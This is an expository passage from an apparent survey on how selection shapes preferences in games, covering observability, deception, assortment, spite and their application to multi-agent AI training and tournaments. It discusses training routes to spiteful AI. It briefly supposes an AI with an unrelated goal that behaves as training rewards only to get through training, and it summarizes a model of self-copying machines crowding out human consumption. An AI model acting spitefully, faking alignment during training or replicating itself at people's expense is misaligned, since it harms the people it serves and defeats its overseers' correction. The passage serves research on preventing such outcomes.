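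Real agents' preferences are usually partly visible to others. Dekel and colleagues find that the results for fully visible and fully hidden preferences mostly extend to these intermediate cases, for outcomes in which everyone takes the same action with certainty.

| Observability | What a stable outcome must be | What is sure to be stable |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Efficient | An efficient strict equilibrium |
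| p slightly below 1 | Efficient | An efficient strict equilibrium |
| p slightly above 0 | A Nash equilibrium | An efficient strict equilibrium |
| p = 0 | A Nash equilibrium | Any strict equilibrium, efficient or not |

The change between the last two rows is abrupt. An inefficient strict equilibrium that is stable when preferences are hidden can become unstable at any positive p, however small.

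Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is such an equilibrium. Let a few indifferent agents enter who defect on residents and on partners they can't identify, and who cooperate when they recognize one of their own. Each entrant recognizes another with probability p, independently, so two entrants treat each other like players who each cooperate with probability p. Their average payoff together is

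$$3p^2 + 5p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 3p - p^2$$

This exceeds 1 for every positive p. At p = 0.1, two entrants average 1.29. Both recognize each other in only one meeting out of a hundred. Far more often, only one recognizes the other, and it cooperates while its partner defects. The cooperator then gets 1 less than it would from mutual defection, and its partner gets 4 more. Each entrant is equally likely to be on either side, so entrants gain on average from meeting each other, and they lose nothing against residents.

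Mutual cooperation doesn't survive at low observability either. As long as unidentified partners receive cooperation, a lone defector earns 5 when its partner doesn't recognize it and at least 1 when its partner does. It therefore averages at least 5 − 4p, which is more than 3 when p is below a half. So for small positive p, the prisoner's dilemma has no stable outcome in which everyone takes the same action. Robson's paper had similarly found that, with the original handshake, mutants in a prisoner's dilemma played once can reach the better outcome only temporarily.

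In the coordination game, by contrast, two entrants who each choose A only on recognizing the other earn an average of 2p² + (1 − p)² together, which beats the residents' 1 only when p is above 2/3. Below that, they mismatch too often. The result at low observability depends on whether a one-sided attempt at the better outcome raises the pair's total payoff. Such an attempt raises the total from 2 to 5 in the prisoner's dilemma but lowers it from 2 to 0 in the coordination game.

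These calculations assume that a player who sees the opponent's type always sees it correctly. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) proves that when signals carry almost no information about the opponent's type, all strict equilibria are stable, no matter how often the signals arrive. To see the effect of errors, suppose entrants are 1 per cent of a population of defectors and always recognize one another, but also mistake one resident in twenty for an entrant. About five out of six of the partners they take for fellow entrants are then residents, who defect on them. The entrants' average payoff is 0.97, and the residents' is slightly more than 1.

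A population in which agents occasionally see one another's preferences with certainty can therefore be less stable than one in which they constantly get poor hints about them. "Partial transparency" describes both, so the term is too vague to use for predicting what selection will do.

### Residents that treat strangers differently

The handshake works because residents respond only to what their partner does, not to who it is. *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009) removes only that restriction from the model. An agent's preferences can then depend on the opponent's type, so it might want one partner to do well and another to do badly in the same situation.

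There is some evidence that people respond to intentions as well as outcomes. In an experiment by Charness and Levine, workers received a wage that combined an employer's intended offer with a random addition or deduction. They responded differently to the same final wage depending on whether it came from a stingy offer and good luck or a generous offer and bad luck. A utility function over final outcomes can't represent that reaction.

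Preferences about preferences are hard to define without circularity. Suppose a spiteful player is happy exactly when its partner is unhappy, and the partner is an altruist who is happy exactly when the spiteful player is. Then the spiteful player is happy only if it is unhappy. Herold and Kuzmics avoid this circularity by first listing type labels, then giving each one a utility function that depends on both players' actions and the opponent's label.

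An inefficient outcome can survive the handshake if residents recognize newcomers and defect on them. Suppose residents playing the prisoner's dilemma each toss a coin to decide whether to cooperate with one another, earning 2.25 each on average. They also want any other type to earn as little as possible, so they defect on every newcomer they recognize. With perfect recognition, a newcomer gets at most 1 from a resident. Even if newcomers cooperate with each other, a group making up 1 per cent of the population averages at most 1.02, while the residents still earn about 2.24.

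The same construction works in every symmetric two-player game with finitely many actions. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff an opponent can hold it to when the player responds as well as it can; in the prisoner's dilemma this is 1. Any symmetric outcome that pays more than the minmax can be the equilibrium play of a stable population. The proof uses a demanding test of stability, in which the residents must be a single type with only one equilibrium among themselves and must earn strictly more than the newcomers in every equilibrium that could follow. The result also holds when observability is slightly less than perfect. Preferences that don't discriminate, by contrast, are typically stable in a weak sense at best.

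Once selection can produce discriminating types, visible preferences no longer guarantee efficiency, and the theory can predict little about the outcome. The population might cooperate, or it might settle on an inefficient outcome and punish anyone who tries to improve it. Herold and Kuzmics point out that allowing a wider set of preferences would not reverse this.

This kind of discrimination may be easy for software. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents might condition their play on each other's source code. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model, players submit programs that can read one another before acting, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Like a discriminating resident, a program that cooperates only with its own kind and defects against all others can protect a bad arrangement as effectively as a good one.

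### Faked preferences

The economist Larry Samuelson objected in 2001 that the indirect approach is vulnerable to agents who fake a visible preference. A decade later, he and Robson argued that a model must let the signals and the reactions to them evolve, because "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible".

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) model agents that inherit both a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication. Higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one deceives the other with some probability. The deceiver then sees its opponent's preferences perfectly and chooses what the opponent believes the deceiver will do. In all other meetings, both agents see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

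Even when deception is easy, efficient play is still necessary for stability. Leaving aside games with coincidental ties between payoffs, Heller and Mohlin prove that a stable population must play efficiently in every match. The reason is again the handshake. If the cleverest residents played badly with each other, a mutant of the same level could invade by copying their behaviour towards everyone else and playing efficiently with its own kind.

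Whether the efficient outcome actually is stable depends on two quantities. The deviation gain is the most a player can add to its fitness by departing alone from the efficient outcome, which is 5 − 3 = 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. The effective cost of deception compares what a higher level costs with how often it succeeds:

$$c = \min_n \frac{\text{fitness cost of level } n}{\text{probability that level } n \text{ deceives the lowest level}}$$

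In games where players have some way to punish, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the deviation gain is smaller than c. Suppose that the only higher level lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 and fools naive cooperators in 20 per cent of meetings. Then c is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. A deceiver gets 5 when it fools a cooperator and 3 otherwise, so the deviation gain is 2 and cooperation is stable. The deceiver averages 2.9 after the 0.5 is subtracted, less than the cooperators' 3. If it fools them in 30 per cent of meetings, c drops to 1.67 and the deceiver averages 3.1. Cooperation is then no longer stable, and since no inefficient outcome can be stable either, the population has no stable outcome.

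An efficient outcome that is also a Nash equilibrium has a deviation gain of zero, so no amount of deception can destabilize it. The theorem on efficiency doesn't cover zero-sum games, where players with different levels of cognitive ability can coexist. For rock-paper-scissors, Heller and Mohlin construct a stable population in which cleverer players beat simpler ones, but the burden of greater cognitive ability offsets their advantage.

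The model's efficiency result depends on strong assumptions. Agents of equal sophistication never deceive each other, and skill at deceiving always comes with equal skill at detecting deception. If an agent could be good at deceiving but poor at detecting deception, or the reverse, two highly sophisticated agents might not recognize each other's preferences, which would undermine the handshake that leads them to efficient outcomes. Heller and Mohlin simplify to keep the model tractable and leave more general relations between the two skills for later work.

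### Visible constraints and hidden users

An AI system could make cooperation credible without revealing anyone's preferences. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, users can choose a "moral" AI, meaning one that can only cooperate. Opponents see which AI they face but not what its user wants. A selfish user can't fake the commitment, because choosing the moral AI means giving up defection.

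The users play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Some are selfish, and the others are conditional cooperators, who gain an extra 3 in utility, but not in fitness, from mutual cooperation. Without AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. Below that, everyone defects and both types earn 1. With the moral AI available, some conditional cooperators adopt it as soon as their type exceeds one sixth of the population, and other conditional cooperators respond by cooperating with the adopters.

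Suppose 40 per cent of users are conditional cooperators. In equilibrium, 70 per cent of these cooperators use the moral AI. This makes both types of user better off, but conditional cooperators earn 1.31 on average while selfish users earn 2.12, because selfish users defect on every moral AI they meet. Selection therefore reduces the share of conditional cooperators towards one sixth, and use of the moral AI falls to zero. Without the moral AI, everyone would defect and the share of conditional cooperators would stay at 40 per cent.

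Selection against conditional cooperators goes further when the moral AI is easier to notice. If opponents notice it only 80 per cent of the time, adoption ends when conditional cooperators are down to 21 per cent of the population instead of 17. Letting people refuse partners can eliminate this selection pressure. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, and both types earn 3. But other equilibria still favour selfish users, and the model doesn't determine which one a population would reach.

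In a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh summarize, transparency has the opposite effect. AI machines can make either goods for people or more AI, and some mutant machines copy themselves faster than their share of the work warrants. When buyers can't perfectly distinguish mutants from other machines, the mutants spread in every stable equilibrium, until all production goes into making more AI and human consumption falls to zero.

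## How do the choice of opponents and the scoring rule change the result?

Hiding agents' preferences from each other removes the commitment effect, but that alone isn't enough for evolution to favour self-interest. Alger and Weibull conclude from their survey that evolution favours it only if the population is also large and its members meet at random. Even when preferences are hidden, agents that tend to meet their own type can evolve something close to a moral rule, and agents that survive by outscoring a few rivals can evolve spite.

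### Meeting one's own type

Assortment, written σ, is the probability that an agent of a rare type meets its own type, minus the probability that any other agent meets the rare type. (In the last section, σ stood for a player's average behaviour.) With random matching in a large population, both probabilities are close to zero, so σ = 0. At σ = 1, agents meet only their own type. σ falls between 0 and 1 when, for example, people deal mostly with relatives or neighbours who got their values from the same source.

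Suppose a few newcomers choose x and the residents choose y. A fraction σ of the newcomers' encounters are with one another and the rest are with residents, so their average fitness is

$$(1-\sigma)\,\pi(x,y) + \sigma\,\pi(x,x)$$

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, study agents whose utility function is this same expression. The first part is the agent's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does. They liken this second part to Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow. They call such an agent Homo moralis and the weight on the second part its degree of morality. Their main theorem is that the stable degree of morality equals σ.

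This is because the residents' utility is then the same function as a rare newcomer's fitness. Residents settle on an action that is a best response to itself under that utility, so a newcomer could not earn more by acting differently. If residents settle on any other action, a newcomer could. The theorem covers newcomers with any continuous utility function, provided that Homo moralis has only one best response to its own behaviour. But any type that acts as Homo moralis does earns just as much, whatever its motives, so the theorem singles out only the behaviour.

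In the prisoner's dilemma, let x and y be the two players' probabilities of cooperating. The payoffs used so far give π(x, y) = 1 − x + 4y − xy. Differentiating Homo moralis's utility with respect to x and then setting x = y gives

$$x^* = \frac{4\sigma - 1}{1+\sigma}$$

with x* = 0 when this is negative and x* = 1 when it exceeds 1. Cooperation starts once σ passes 1/4 and is complete from σ = 2/3. Alger and Weibull plot the same game with 2 added to every payoff, which doesn't affect the result.

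| Assortment | Chance that residents cooperate | Residents' payoff | Payoff of rare defectors | Payoff of rare full cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 2/3 | 2.56 | 2.33 | 2.50 |
| σ = 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Residents would score higher with full cooperation at σ = 0.5, but it wouldn't last, because newcomers that cooperated half the time would average 3.125 among full cooperators, who score 3.

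This result also means that selection can favour an agent that is incoherent by the usual definition. At σ = 0.5, Homo moralis values cooperating with probability 2/3 at 2.56, cooperating for certain at 2.50 and defecting for certain at 2.33. An agent that maximizes expected utility never ranks a random mixture of two options above both of them, because that would violate the independence axiom. Alger and Weibull point out that Homo moralis generally violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in this way. It still maximizes a well-defined function, but one that depends on whole strategies rather than the outcomes they lead to.

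Homo moralis behaves identically to an altruist that puts weight σ on its partner's payoff in the externality game, but Alger separates the two with the stag hunt. A player who hunts hare gets 1 whatever its partner does. Hunting stag gives each player, for example, 3 if both do it, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Suppose everyone hunts hare and σ = 0.5. An altruist that switched to stag would lose 1 and its partner would gain nothing, so it stays with hare however much weight it puts on its partner's payoff. Homo moralis values hunting stag at half of 3, or 1.5, which is more than the 1 it gets from hare, so it switches. Rare stag hunters would earn exactly 1.5 in this population, so they can invade hare-hunting altruists.

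If agents can also see each other's preferences, assortment combines with the commitment effect. Alger reports that the stable weight on the partner's payoff is then above σ when actions are strategic complements and below σ when they are substitutes.

### Choosing partners

*Homo Moralis* takes σ, the degree of assortment, as given. Wang and Wu instead let agents choose their partners, so assortment depends on the agents' preferences. A matching is stable when no two agents would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. Partners can also agree to take different roles, for example by tossing a coin to decide who takes which.

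In one prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 8, and the pair's total is highest when one player cooperates and the other defects. Full altruists care only about the total, so they are willing to cooperate every time and get 0 while self-interested partners get 8. Self-interested agents would never accept this, but when two of them meet, they both defect and get 1 each. Wang and Wu prove that no fixed weighted average of altruism and self-interest avoids problems in every game.

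They find two kinds of preference that do better. "Morally constrained selfish" agents first insist on the highest total for the pair, then seek the most for themselves. If two of them are getting a poor deal, they can leave, pair up and toss a coin for the roles, which gives each an average of 4. "Parochial efficient" agents get utility only from partners of their own type, and try to maximize the total with them.

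Only the parochial agents keep their advantage when types are hidden. A morally constrained agent may stay in its current match because, if it proposes a new one, someone of another type might accept and then behave badly. A parochial agent gets nothing it values from a partner of another type, so it has nothing to lose by proposing. In every stable outcome, agents sort themselves completely by whatever labels others can observe, and any group that might contain parochial agents plays efficiently.

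Agents can thus play efficiently even when their preferences are hidden, which random matching did not guarantee. But the model describes only the outcome of a frictionless search for partners and does not show how agents reach it or how long that takes.

Without partner choice, favouring one's own type can have a much worse effect. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, simulate the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Players meet at random, and some make better offers to their own type and worse ones to others. Once this prejudice passes a threshold, the share of players who offer little and demand a lot jumps, and they come to dominate. The jump becomes clearer as the population grows.

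### Small populations

In a small population, assortment is negative even when agents meet at random. A lone newcomer among N agents never meets its own type, while each of the other N − 1 agents meets it with probability 1/(N − 1), so σ = −1/(N − 1) by the definition above.

The same number appears when selection compares an agent with its rivals. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended evolutionary stability to populations of limited size. Suppose N agents play in pairs, one newcomer chooses m and everyone else chooses s. Following Schaffer, Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, compares the newcomer with the average of the other N − 1 agents. One of them is playing against the newcomer and the rest are playing against each other, so the newcomer fails to spread if

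$$\pi(m,s) \;\le\; \frac{\pi(s,m) + (N-2)\,\pi(s,s)}{N-1}$$

The newcomer's choice has no effect on π(s, s). The most dangerous newcomer is therefore the one that maximizes

$$\pi(m,s) - \frac{1}{N-1}\,\pi(s,m)$$

This is the utility of a spiteful agent with α = −1/(N − 1). A population can resist every newcomer only if it already behaves as such agents would. With two agents, α is −1, and each agent cares only about its margin over the other. With 50, α is about −0.02, so the agents are nearly self-interested.

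Suppose one of N agents can give up c of its own payoff to reduce one rival's payoff by h. The rivals' average payoff falls by h/(N − 1), so the agent gains relative to that average when h is greater than c(N − 1). If c is 1, h has to exceed 1 when there are two agents and 49 when there are 50. If the action instead reduces every rival's payoff by h, their average falls by the full h, and the agent gains relative to it whenever h exceeds c, however many rivals there are.

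The result depends on how many of the agents being compared an action affects. In the earlier example about managers' pay, the two competing firms' profits depend on how many other firms selection compares them with, including firms in separate but identical markets.

| Firms compared | Weight on the rival's profit | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, in one market | −1 | 5 | 0 |
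| 4, in two markets | −1/3 | 3.75 | 9.4 |
| 50, in 25 markets | −1/49 | 3.36 | 11.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.33 | 11.1 |

When selection compares the two firms only with each other, they expand until the price equals the cost and neither makes a profit. A firm with market power can give up some profit and still outlast its rivals if they lose more. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* presents this kind of spite as a reason to doubt Friedman's claim that competition leaves only profit-maximizers. Unlike the objection from commitment, this objection holds when no firm knows what the others are trying to maximize.

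Spite can also make agents overspend when they compete for a prize. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, study contests in which spending more raises the chance of winning. They show that stable spending is n/(n − 1) times what self-interested players would spend, where n is the number of potential contestants. If two contestants compete for a prize of 100 and their chances are proportional to their spending, self-interested players spend 25 each. Selection on relative success raises this to 50 each, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. With 50 contestants, spending is only about 2 per cent higher than it would be among self-interested players.

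With just two agents, relative selection turns any game into a zero-sum one, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) analyses this transformation, which replaces each player's payoff with its lead over the other:

$$\Delta(x,y) = \pi(x,y) - \pi(y,x)$$

In the coordination game from the last section, the two players always get the same payoff, so the lead Δ is always zero. Selection on the lead alone therefore can't favour the best outcome over a complete failure to coordinate. In some other games, no action is stable because the leads form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

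Small numbers and assortment can act together. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020) model populations divided into groups, with migration between them. In their model, individuals act partly from self-interest, partly from the Kantian motive and partly from a concern about other group members' payoffs, which arises from limited resources within the group and the risk of conflict with other groups.

### Beating the average, the opponent or everyone

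A large population doesn't prevent spite if survival depends on outscoring your current opponent. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) models agents that may switch to their opponent's type after scoring less than that opponent. The chance of switching depends partly on the scores in that encounter and partly on how well the two types do on average. If the encounter has weight w, selection acts as if each payoff were the player's own minus w times its opponent's.

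In a simulation of 1,000 agents playing a version of hawk-dove, each agent's score is its own payoff minus w times its opponent's. The population settles at 667 hawks when w = 0 and 815 when w = 0.1, and the doves die out when w = 0.2. If agents in a population of this size were scored only against the average payoff, the weight on the opponent's payoff would be only about −0.001.

The result doesn't depend on hawks doing well. In a second version of the game, two hawks that meet lose 0.5 each, two doves that meet get 0.5 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 1 and the dove gets 0. If selection depends only on average payoffs, the population settles at half hawks and half doves, with a mean payoff of 0.25. If it depends only on payoffs within the encounter, hawks replace doves one at a time until every agent earns −0.5.

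Keeping only the top scorer creates a different incentive. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that harming other agents then raises one's own chance of coming first. Suppose one of 50 agents has 100 points, its strongest rival has 103 and the rest have fewer than 95. If it gives up 1 point to take 5 from the leader, it wins by 99 to 98. If agents were compared with the average instead, the same move would be a mistake, since the agent would lose 1 point and lower its rivals' average by only about 0.1. Under the top-scorer rule, taking points from any of the other 48 agents would gain it nothing. This rule therefore favors agents that can identify their closest competitors and harm them at little loss to themselves, even in a large population.

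### Four routes to spite in AI

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote their report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems. They define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. This definition is broader than a fixed negative α because it includes a desire for revenge and hostility towards a particular group. They worry that a spiteful AI would be less averse to a destructive conflict because it would value its opponent's losses.

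They describe four ways in which training could produce spite:

- Spite might work as a visible commitment that makes others give way, as in the externality game.
- It might directly raise an agent's score, as when developers keep only the top scorer or train agents on zero-sum games.
- An AI might pick it up from people, for example by imitating someone who retaliates even when it brings no benefit.
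- It might result from a lesson that generalizes badly. If the threat of a harsh punishment keeps everyone cooperating throughout training, no agent ever carries it out, so training never penalizes its harshness.

For the second route, Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute performance. If a developer keeps every agent that scores above a fixed standard, an agent gains nothing by giving up some of its own score to harm a rival. This doesn't address the other routes, and it has no effect in a zero-sum game, where a rival's loss is already part of the agent's own score. They therefore also suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and removing games in which actions are strategic substitutes. For the third route, they suggest filtering the human examples that an AI learns from.

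Any such change has to allow punishment that deters bad behaviour. A test that counted every punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff as spite would penalize agents for enforcing agreements. Macé and colleagues say that better tests are still needed to distinguish spite from deterrence.

Macé and colleagues also consider whether less spiteful agents would be easier to exploit. An AI that serves its users well might get worse offers from competitors who expect it to avoid a damaging fight. They think this effect would be small, because competitors may not know what shaped the AI's preferences or may have already committed themselves to a strategy. They also expect reducing spite to matter most when developers have failed to give an AI the goals they intended, and a weaker bargaining position is less of a loss for such an AI. They consider reducing spite only "moderately more likely"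 to help than to harm. Their point about what competitors know is weaker for a developer that publishes its training methods, since competitors could then learn what had changed.

It is also uncertain how much a change in training would affect an AI's final goals. Macé and colleagues think such a change could help if motives formed early in training persist, or if the AI ends up wanting roughly what training rewarded. It would do little if the AI had acquired some unrelated goal and was behaving as training rewarded only to get through training.

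### Tournaments that don't reward spite

Researchers often look for good strategies by inviting people to submit programs and having every program play every other. *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, a Cooperative AI Foundation post by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, argues that paying entrants in proportion to their programs' scores would remove the incentive for spite but would also pay people merely for entering. Much of the reward is also prestige, which organizers can't hand out in proportion to scores. Most tournaments therefore rank the programs.

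Judging programs by rank rather than total score makes it worthwhile to harm an opponent. Oesterheld imagines a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a program occasionally gets a chance to remove 100 points from its opponent's score, undetected and without changing its own. This does nothing for a program whose only goal is a high score, but a program whose goal is a high rank should always do it. He thinks the problem is minor in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where there are few ways to hurt an opponent without giving up many points, and expects it to be more serious in complex games.

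His solution is to divide the entrants at random into two groups. Each program plays only against programs in the other group, and the organizers rank it only against programs in its own. Lowering an opponent's score then can't improve a program's rank, because the two are never ranked together. Academic conferences use the same principle when they avoid asking authors to review papers that compete with their own.

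The main drawback of the division is that it provides less information about each program. With 40 entrants, a program meets 20 opponents (the post gives 19) instead of 39. The division also doesn't fix another problem with ranking. If only the top places count, a program that has a 10 per cent chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores nothing may be a better entry than one that reliably scores 90 and finishes between tenth and twentieth.

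Outsiders could also bring back the incentive for spite. If the organizers publish the programs, anyone can run the full tournament and announce a single winner. If they publish only the scores, readers may still compare the two groups. Publishing scores relative to each group's winner would not fully prevent this, because readers could use similar programs in both groups, such as two that always defect, to infer how the winners compare. Publishing only the ranks would prevent the comparison, but it would also hide whether the runner-up had almost won and could make risky entries even more attractive.

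## Do the results carry over to self-play and population-based training?

In the economists' models, each type keeps its preference for life and multiplies when it does well. Machine-learning programs usually adjust one network's behaviour a little after each batch of games instead, and only some also copy whole agents. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) treats natural selection and reinforcement learning as the same kind of feedback at different scales. Natural selection changes how common each strategy is in a population, while reinforcement learning changes how likely one agent is to take each action. Equations resembling the replicator dynamics describe both processes.

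Even so, the two processes select different things. When types compete in a population, each type's preference survives or disappears along with its behaviour. Within a single network, only actions compete, and any preference is a by-product of the actions selected.

### What each training method selects

Whether an evolutionary result applies to a training method depends on what the method changes, which score it uses, who the opponents are and what they can observe.

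| Method | What the program changes | Score | Opponents | What opponents can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with one network | The network's weights, slightly, after each batch of games | The reward of the side that made the moves | A current copy | Moves in the game |
| League of past opponents | The weights of agents in training, while past versions stay frozen | The training agent's own reward | Current rivals and frozen past versions | Moves in the game |
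| Shared team reward | The weights of each team member | The team's total reward | Teammates, sometimes with a rival team | Moves in the game |
| Population-based training with evolved internal rewards | Weights, by reinforcement learning; weights, settings and internal rewards, by copying and mutation | The internal reward for learning, and wins or points for copying | Other members of the population | Moves in the game, and in one experiment everyone's recent rewards |

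Few researchers have compared these methods with models of preference evolution, so most of the predictions below are inferences.

The best-known league trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II about as well as champion players. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, explain that its developers drew opponents from several pools, each of which forced the agent to learn particular strategies. In two-player zero-sum games, highly skilled players tend to use only a few strategies, which beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that practises only against its current self can forget how to beat an older strategy, and a league keeps that strategy among the agent's opponents.

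StarCraft II, like chess and Go, is zero-sum, so an agent's attitude to its opponent has no effect on its choices. The opponent's payoff is always the negative of the agent's own, which gives

$$V_i = u_i + \alpha u_j = (1-\alpha)\,u_i$$

In a zero-sum game, all agents with α below 1 rank the options in the same order. An egoist, an altruist with α = 0.5 and a spiteful agent with α = −1 therefore make the same moves and earn the same score, so selection cannot favour one over another. Training on zero-sum games might still leave an agent spiteful in other situations, as Macé and colleagues fear, but the cause would be how the network generalizes.

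Selection also cannot change α when developers train every agent on the team's total reward, because that sets α to 1. Selection can therefore act on social preferences only when both sides can gain or lose together and the developers have not already fixed how much each agent's reward depends on the others.

### Why playing a copy differs from meeting one's own type

In the prisoner's dilemma, self-play with the usual learning rule leads to defection, because each update treats the opponent's behaviour as fixed. Alger and Weibull's theorem would instead predict full cooperation if self-play counted as complete assortment (σ = 1), which it resembles because an agent always meets itself.

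Let x be the network's probability of cooperating and y its opponent's, so that its payoff is 1 − x + 4y − xy, as before. The program raises the probability of whichever action did better against the opponent that the network actually faced. In effect, it follows the slope

$$\frac{\partial \pi(x,y)}{\partial x} = -1 - y$$

This is negative for every y. In self-play y equals x, but the program calculates the slope before the copy changes, so the calculation leaves out the copy's improvement. Both sides' moves push the shared weights towards defection.

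Suppose that a program instead tries out slightly different values of x, lets each variant play only against its own copies, and keeps the one with the highest score. That score is

$$\pi(x,x) = 1 + 3x - x^2$$

Its slope is 3 − 2x, which is positive for every x from 0 to 1. At x = 0.5, the first slope is −1.5 and the second is 2. The same games between the same copies produce defection under reinforcement learning and cooperation when the program selects whole policies. Only selection of whole policies has assortment in the economists' sense, because a variant that cooperates more also meets partners that cooperate more. Reinforcement learning also produces cooperation if the program credits each side's moves with the pair's total, which amounts to a shared team reward.

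Copying agents within a larger population doesn't create assortment by itself. If one agent's descendants fill half the population, they often meet one another, but everyone else meets them just as often.

Even when a learner treats its opponent's strategy as fixed, the opponent's moves can vary. In a repeated game, a fixed strategy can reward cooperation, so purely selfish learners can learn to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 learners that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. A player that cooperates loses c, and its partner gains b. Each learner has one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates and another after its partner defects. Its degree of reciprocity, r, is the first probability minus the second.

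If a player cooperates slightly more often, its partner's rate of cooperation rises by r times as much. The player gains br and loses c for each unit of extra cooperation, so it benefits from cooperating more whenever r exceeds c/b. In the main simulations c/b is one half, so the player benefits only if its partner is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection.

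When every learner had the same learning rate, so that all took equally large steps for a given slope, the population ended in constant defection. When learning rates varied widely, it ended in generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that almost always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. Every population first went through a phase in which learners stopped forgiving defection. Slow learners still reciprocated enough during that phase to make cooperation advantageous afterwards. In some games a learner played itself, but Wolfe and Plotkin found that these games made no meaningful difference. That is unsurprising, since they were only one in 2,500 and the update still treated the copy's strategy as fixed.

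Every learner in the second population was following its own payoff, and the cooperation came entirely from strategies that made cooperation worthwhile for selfish learners. An observer who judged only by moves might wrongly conclude that training had selected altruism.

### When opponents adapt in time

The commitment effect occurs only if opponents respond while the program is still scoring play. In the externality game at k = 0.5, an altruist with α = 1/3 scores slightly lower than self-interested players do with one another until its partner adjusts, and slightly higher afterwards. If the partner adjusts in a single step, altruism gives a higher total score only when more than about 63 per cent of the scored play comes after the adjustment.

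McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) studied this timing with pairs of learners in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*. Each learner has a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. It repeatedly tries a small random change to these probabilities, and its learning rule determines whether it keeps the change. A selfish learner keeps any change that raises its own payoff against its partner's current strategy.

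Under the rival rule, a learner mostly keeps changes that raise the pair's total payoff while the two players' payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they drift apart. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6 per cent of 100,000 runs. When one of them switched to the rival rule, most runs ended in cooperation. That learner came to cooperate only if its partner did, which gave the selfish partner an incentive to cooperate too.

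McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules spread according to the payoffs they produced. The outcome depended on how many times learners could revise their strategies before their payoffs were compared. With fewer than about 20 revisions, selfish learning won whatever the starting mix. After about 60, the rival rule could spread from one learner in a thousand and replace selfish learning. In between, whichever rule was already common enough won.

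This result resembles the commitment effect, although the selfish partner responds to a strategy shaped by the other's aims without ever observing the aims themselves. Simple altruism would not have worked, because learners that valued only the pair's total payoff ended up cooperating unconditionally and were exploited. Learners that valued only equal payoffs got equal but low ones. The comparison shows that selfish learning can be invaded, but it involved only two rules at a time, and a third might invade the winner. The rival rule does not invade in games where selfish learners already reach the highest total payoff.

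Most training methods give opponents less time to respond. In self-play, the opponent's weights stay the same throughout a game, so it can respond only to what it has observed in that game. Any change to its weights comes after the game is scored. A frozen opponent in a league can also react during a game, but its weights never change in response to the agent it faces. In these two methods, a commitment should therefore benefit an agent only if opponents can recognize it and respond before the game ends. Opponents with memory might be able to do this in long games.

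Population-based training can score an agent over thousands of games while its opponents keep learning, so timing is less of an obstacle. But in a large population, an agent's commitment has little influence on what any one opponent learns, because the two rarely play together. If 50 agents play in random groups of five, each takes part in only 8 per cent of another's games. McAvoy and colleagues simulated learners that kept the same partner throughout, which is the arrangement most favourable to commitment.

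### The capture-the-flag agents

The agents that learned Capture the Flag are the best-known case in which a program selected internal rewards as well as policies. Because of how that system worked, we can't infer from its success whether selection favours altruism or spite.

The internal rewards put a weight on each of 13 events. Jaderberg and colleagues made the weights positive for successes by the agent and its teammates and negative for successes by opponents, and only the initial sizes were random. Mutation later raised or lowered a weight by 20 per cent, which cannot change its sign, so evolution could shrink the reward for a teammate's success but could not turn it into a penalty.

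Within those limits, the rewards changed during training. Early on, agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled. Hurting the other team is part of winning this game, so these changes are not evidence of spite.

The scoring rule also greatly limited any effect of assortment. For each comparison, the program estimated how likely a team of copies of one agent was to beat a team of copies of another. If the first agent's chance was below 70 per cent, the loser copied the winner's weights, settings and internal rewards. But the program based this estimate on games with mixed teams and assumed that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. A trait that helps only when two copies play on the same team would therefore hardly have raised an agent's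 rating.

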